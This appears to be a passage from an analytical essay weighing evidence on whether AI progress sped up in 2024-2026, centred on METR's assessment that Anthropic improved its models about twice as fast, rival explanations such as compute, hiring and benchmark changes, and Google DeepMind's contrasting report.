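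The gains from reinforcement learning could still have been temporary, even though progress stayed steady in 2026. Pretraining also improved quickly that year and AI tools began to help researchers, so gains from these sources may have replaced those from reinforcement learning as the latter ran out.

### A change in the tests

A change in the benchmarks could also explain part of the break. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these tasks, so the index may have shifted toward their strengths just as these models came out.

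Scores on the newer benchmarks also rise more for a given gain in capability. In Epoch's fit, their average slope is about 1.5 times that of older ones. The index is designed to correct for such differences, but its fitting method shrinks large slopes to keep the estimates stable. Without that shrinkage, the ratio is about two. If two is closer to the truth, the index exaggerates later progress by up to a third (2/1.5). That would be enough to produce the smallest speed-up in Epoch's interval, but not one of 1.85x.

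METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. About a quarter of them are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The acceleration begins around when models had mastered the short ones. Suppose a long task consists of ten short actions and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement at short actions would then look like an acceleration once long tasks made up most of the test.

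The agreement between the ECI and METR's time horizon is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. *A Rosetta Stone* found that capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, so the two measures largely move together and may have the same distortion. Its method for detecting accelerations also produces many false positives, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

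However, a change in tests can't explain gains on a test that stayed the same. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 29 percentage points on the same GPQA questions, and Epoch's estimate of a tenfold gain uses one benchmark at a time. These comparisons show a jump when reasoning models appeared. They are weaker evidence of how fast progress was afterward, so the change in benchmarks may still have made the later trend look steeper than it was. The essay calls its explanation far from conclusive.

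### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence is strongest against the simplest explanation, that progress sped up because compute, spending or headcount grew faster. That would have required growth several times as large as any on record, and most of the increases came too late. The 2023 chip surge may plausibly have contributed, because it came early enough and labs need experiments to find new methods. Changes in the benchmarks probably explain some of the measured speed-up, but not the gains on individual tests.

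A better training method is the best-supported explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Whether the faster pace lasts depends on which term in the growth formula reasoning training changed. If it multiplied A once, capabilities jumped and progress should return to its old rate. If it raised γ, each later increase in compute produces more capability than before, and the faster pace can last as long as compute keeps growing. Labs were still scaling up reinforcement learning for much of the period since 2024, which would keep progress fast in either case.

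The chip surge's role is even harder for outsiders to determine. They would need a lab's own records of how much compute its researchers used each month in 2023 and 2024, and of which experiments led to reasoning training. Neither OpenAI nor its rivals have published such records.

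## Anthropic's speed-up of 2025 and 2026, tested with internal data

In 2026 Anthropic let METR compare the lab's inputs with the progress of its models, using internal data on training compute, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. Outsiders rarely get to make this comparison. METR examined whether faster-growing inputs had caused a speed-up that began around October 2025, separate from the one in 2024.

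One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether compute and other inputs grew faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic confirmed this in its amended share-sale filing of November 10, based on what it expects from future models.

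### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free in the work. It saw the unreleased models' scores but didn't ask to try the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

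METR controlled the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need this material to check what caused the speed-up, though it might not settle the matter, since METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

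Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

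METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't looking for one.

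### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

| Analysis | Speed of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
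| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7x |

A speed-up of 1.9x would mean that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its old rate, in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of difficulty among the tasks. Changing the assumed spread alone can move the estimate to either end of the range in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The arbitrary scale is again a problem, and here it could reduce the speed-up to almost nothing.

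METR judged overall, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

The 1.4x result casts doubt on whether the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic. METR suggests that the main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the speed-up. Such a period would fit nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic's models show no break in trend in 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, the industry's frontier accelerated.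 Some of Anthropic's later speed-up may therefore have come from catching up with gains that OpenAI had already made.

Public scores give a rough check. Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is about 1.4 times the trend of 14 points a year, which is closer to METR's figure for all developers than to its figure for Anthropic. Two models are weak evidence, though, especially if Epoch recalibrated the index in between.

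### Training compute and hiring

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic had given it figures for the compute used in each kind of training, so METR could directly compare compute growth before and after October 2025.

A rough calculation from public numbers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had put its earlier pace at about 15.5 AECI points a year, so a 1.9x speed-up adds about 14 points a year. In the Llama models, ten times as much training compute added about 9 points on Epoch's similar scale. At that rate, after one year Anthropic would have needed about 35 times the training compute that its old growth would have given it. That is very hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

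Hiring doesn't seem to explain the speed-up. Anthropic had already been hiring quickly, and that hiring supported the old pace of progress. Hiring could have raised the pace only if staff had grown faster than before, but official headcounts show growth slowing after 2024. Cotra likewise assumes that the human workforce grew at about its old rate. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. People inside a fast-growing company can easily get this impression, because each year's new hires do a lot of the new work. The researcher could still be right if the new hires were unusually good, which headcounts don't measure.

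### Mythos and the compute trend

The argument over compute began months before METR's assessment. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the company's previous AECI trend. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depended heavily on where the new trend began: 1.86x if it started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28x if it started with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos, and the 4.28x estimate is based on little more than a line between two models.

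Skeptics thought Mythos was simply a much larger model. Ryan Greenblatt guessed it had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, roughly what the long-run trend in the largest training runs implied for 2026. On this view, Anthropic's earlier models had been small for their time, and Mythos brought the company back to the trend. This catch-up would be the one-time gain Todd described.

Claude Opus 4.7 is good evidence for the skeptics. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos, but Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the old trend. If research across the company had suddenly become much faster, this smaller model should have benefited too, unless its development had started too early.

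The size of the jump also fits, although Greenblatt's guess now looks too high. Nesov's more recent guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 is about four times his figure for the Opus 4 series. If Mythos Preview used about as much compute as Fable 5, the Llama results imply a gain of about 5.4 points, nearly all of the 5.8. But this relies on two guesses, and Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. It said AI had given no significant help, but wouldn't publish the details.

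The models after Mythos are harder for the skeptics to explain. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and METR also found that these models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible. A return to the compute trend may therefore explain much of the Mythos jump, but it explains the year as a whole poorly.

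### From 2x progress to 80% AI

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It considered this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, as Lorica also reports. Anthropic's code output is consistent with this, since it suggests that AI made research at most about 1.3 times as fast in the last quarter of 2025.

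Some of the support comes from the interviews. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the continuing speed-up. Readers therefore can't reconstruct the estimate.

Cotra instead works out how much AI must have helped researchers if METR is right. If better algorithms and larger training runs each contributed half of the old rate of progress, and total progress doubles while training compute stays on its trend, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds of the old progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's figures are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

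If algorithmic progress depends equally on labor and research compute, and compute stays on its old trend, then

speed of algorithmic progress = (labor speed-up)^0.5

so the labor speed-up has to be the square of 2x to 3x, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raises this to about 10x, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. It would be as if researchers experienced ten days for every day that passed outside.

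Anthropic's staff similarly estimated, in informal Slack emoji polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Ten times is well above the 2.5x that Kwa estimated for METR (2026) in July and the roughly 5x that Redwood Research thought a doubling would require. The gap could mean that AI improved a lot between July and October, or that research compute didn't stay on its old trend.

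### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli argues that much of the speed-up METR attributes to AI came from Anthropic's extra research compute. He uses Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, which has exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for research compute.

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have more ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. In the formula, the benefit of a little more compute is proportional to (labor / compute)^0.55. If the price of compute stays the same, the lab should buy more until the ratio of labor to compute returns to its original level, which takes K times as much research compute. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the speed-up and the added compute for 45%.

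Applied to METR's 80%, this split gives AI 44% of the total acceleration and research compute 36%, with 20% left for other causes. For a doubling of progress, the three parts are speed-ups of 1.36x, 1.28x and 1.15x, which multiply to 2x. (This treats the doubling as faster software progress alone. If software had to speed up more than that, as Cotra argues, each part would be larger but the shares would be the same.)

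The result depends on how much research compute rose with researchers' productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of K and compute by a factor of K^r, then r is 1 when the lab adjusts compute fully and 0 when it doesn't adjust it at all. The table shows what a 2x speed-up requires if AI and the extra compute it prompted account for 80% of that speed-up.

| Adjustment made (r) | Researcher uplift needed (K) | Extra research compute | AI's own share of the speed-up |
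|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7x | None | 80% |
| One-third | 2.2x | 1.3x | 63% |
| One-half | 2.0x | 1.4x | 57% |
| 1 | 1.7x | 1.7x | 44% |

AI's own share falls below half only if Anthropic made at least about three-quarters of the adjustment. Tadepalli thinks it did, because deciding how to allocate compute is one of the most important things a frontier lab does. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, gives his answers to several objections.

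Rising prices are the most serious complication. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and from customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. Higher prices make the lab adjust its compute less, which leaves AI with more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute, instead of 55%, only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5x with every doubling of compute. This matches the formula, in which such a price rise gives an r of about 0.3. A rise that steep seems unlikely in general, but Anthropic paid heavily for short-term capacity in 2026, so an r of 1 is probably too high.

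A larger exponent for labor would also restore AI's share. If labor's exponent were 0.9, AI would get 90% of the shared credit. But under this formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget in proportion to the exponents, so Anthropic would spend nine times as much on research staff as on research compute. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute.

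A bigger gap in his evidence is that he infers the extra compute from what a sensible lab would do, without observing it. Anthropic's compute spending did grow faster in 2026 than in 2025, enough to put it at about 1.6 times the level that 2025's growth rate would have produced after a year. That is close to the 1.7x in the table's last row. But spending grew about 4x per year on average from 2023 to 2025, and compared with that rate the excess nearly disappears. The spending totals also reflect higher prices and include the cost of serving customers.

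Anthropic now publishes some data on how it allocates compute, but not how the split between research and customers has changed over time. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. It also expected no significant shortage of experimental compute over the next year, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can add more.

### Compute that AI made worth buying

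METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can both be right, because whether the extra compute is a separate cause depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so both AI's direct contribution and the chips' contribution would disappear, which supports the 80%. With AI assistance but no extra chips, only AI's direct contribution would remain, which supports the 44%.

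METR's figure is better for judging whether AI set off the acceleration, while Tadepalli's is more useful for predicting what would happen if chips ran short or a government limited research compute. He argues that his result supports such limits. In his example, capping research compute at its old trend would reduce the 2x speed-up to about 1.6x.

This reconciliation could be wrong for two reasons. Anthropic's revenue and funding grew very quickly in 2026, so the company would probably have bought some of the extra compute even if AI had not helped its researchers, and that portion is a separate cause by any standard. It is also unclear whether METR had already counted research compute among the other factors that make up the remaining 20%. If it had, subtracting compute's share from the 80% would remove it twice.

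Tadepalli's version does fit the independent estimates of researcher uplift better. Cotra's 4x to 9x assumes that research compute stayed on its old trend. If compute rose in step with labor, the same progress would need an uplift of only 2x to 3x before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and Kwa's 2.5x is in the middle of that range. This is indirect evidence that research compute at Anthropic grew faster than before, but it is weak because the uplift estimates are so uncertain.

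### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report for the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and found that humans remained involved even where AI had automated some components.

That month, the technology site Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more compute and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Evidently, a lab can use AI for most of its coding without measurably speeding up its progress, so Anthropic's code figures alone would be weak evidence for an acceleration.

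The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a few weeks later. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more help from AI each year to keep up its old pace. AI may also have become more useful since Google finished the report. But his remark about recent progress and faster releases is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement than an index measured over several models.

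### From one lab to the industry

Anthropic's case makes it likely that a lab can speed up without faster growth in training compute. That makes a similar explanation for the 2024 break more believable, but AI assistance came too late to have caused it. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so it contains almost no data from before that break.

Anthropic is also an atypical lab. Epoch AI judged that it had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so it had more room to catch up. Its researchers may use AI more effectively than others, and its baseline may have been unusually slow. Google's result alone shows that Anthropic's 2x speed-up shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

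If extra research compute contributed much to Anthropic's speed-up, other labs couldn't all copy it at once. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1, for example, only because another lab gave up the chips. If every lab's researchers became 1.7 times as productive while the industry's research compute stayed on its old trend, progress would be about 1.36 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. A single lab that could buy all the chips it wanted would progress 1.7 times as fast. Labs could narrow the gap by moving chips from serving customers to research, but they would lose some of the revenue that pays for the chips.
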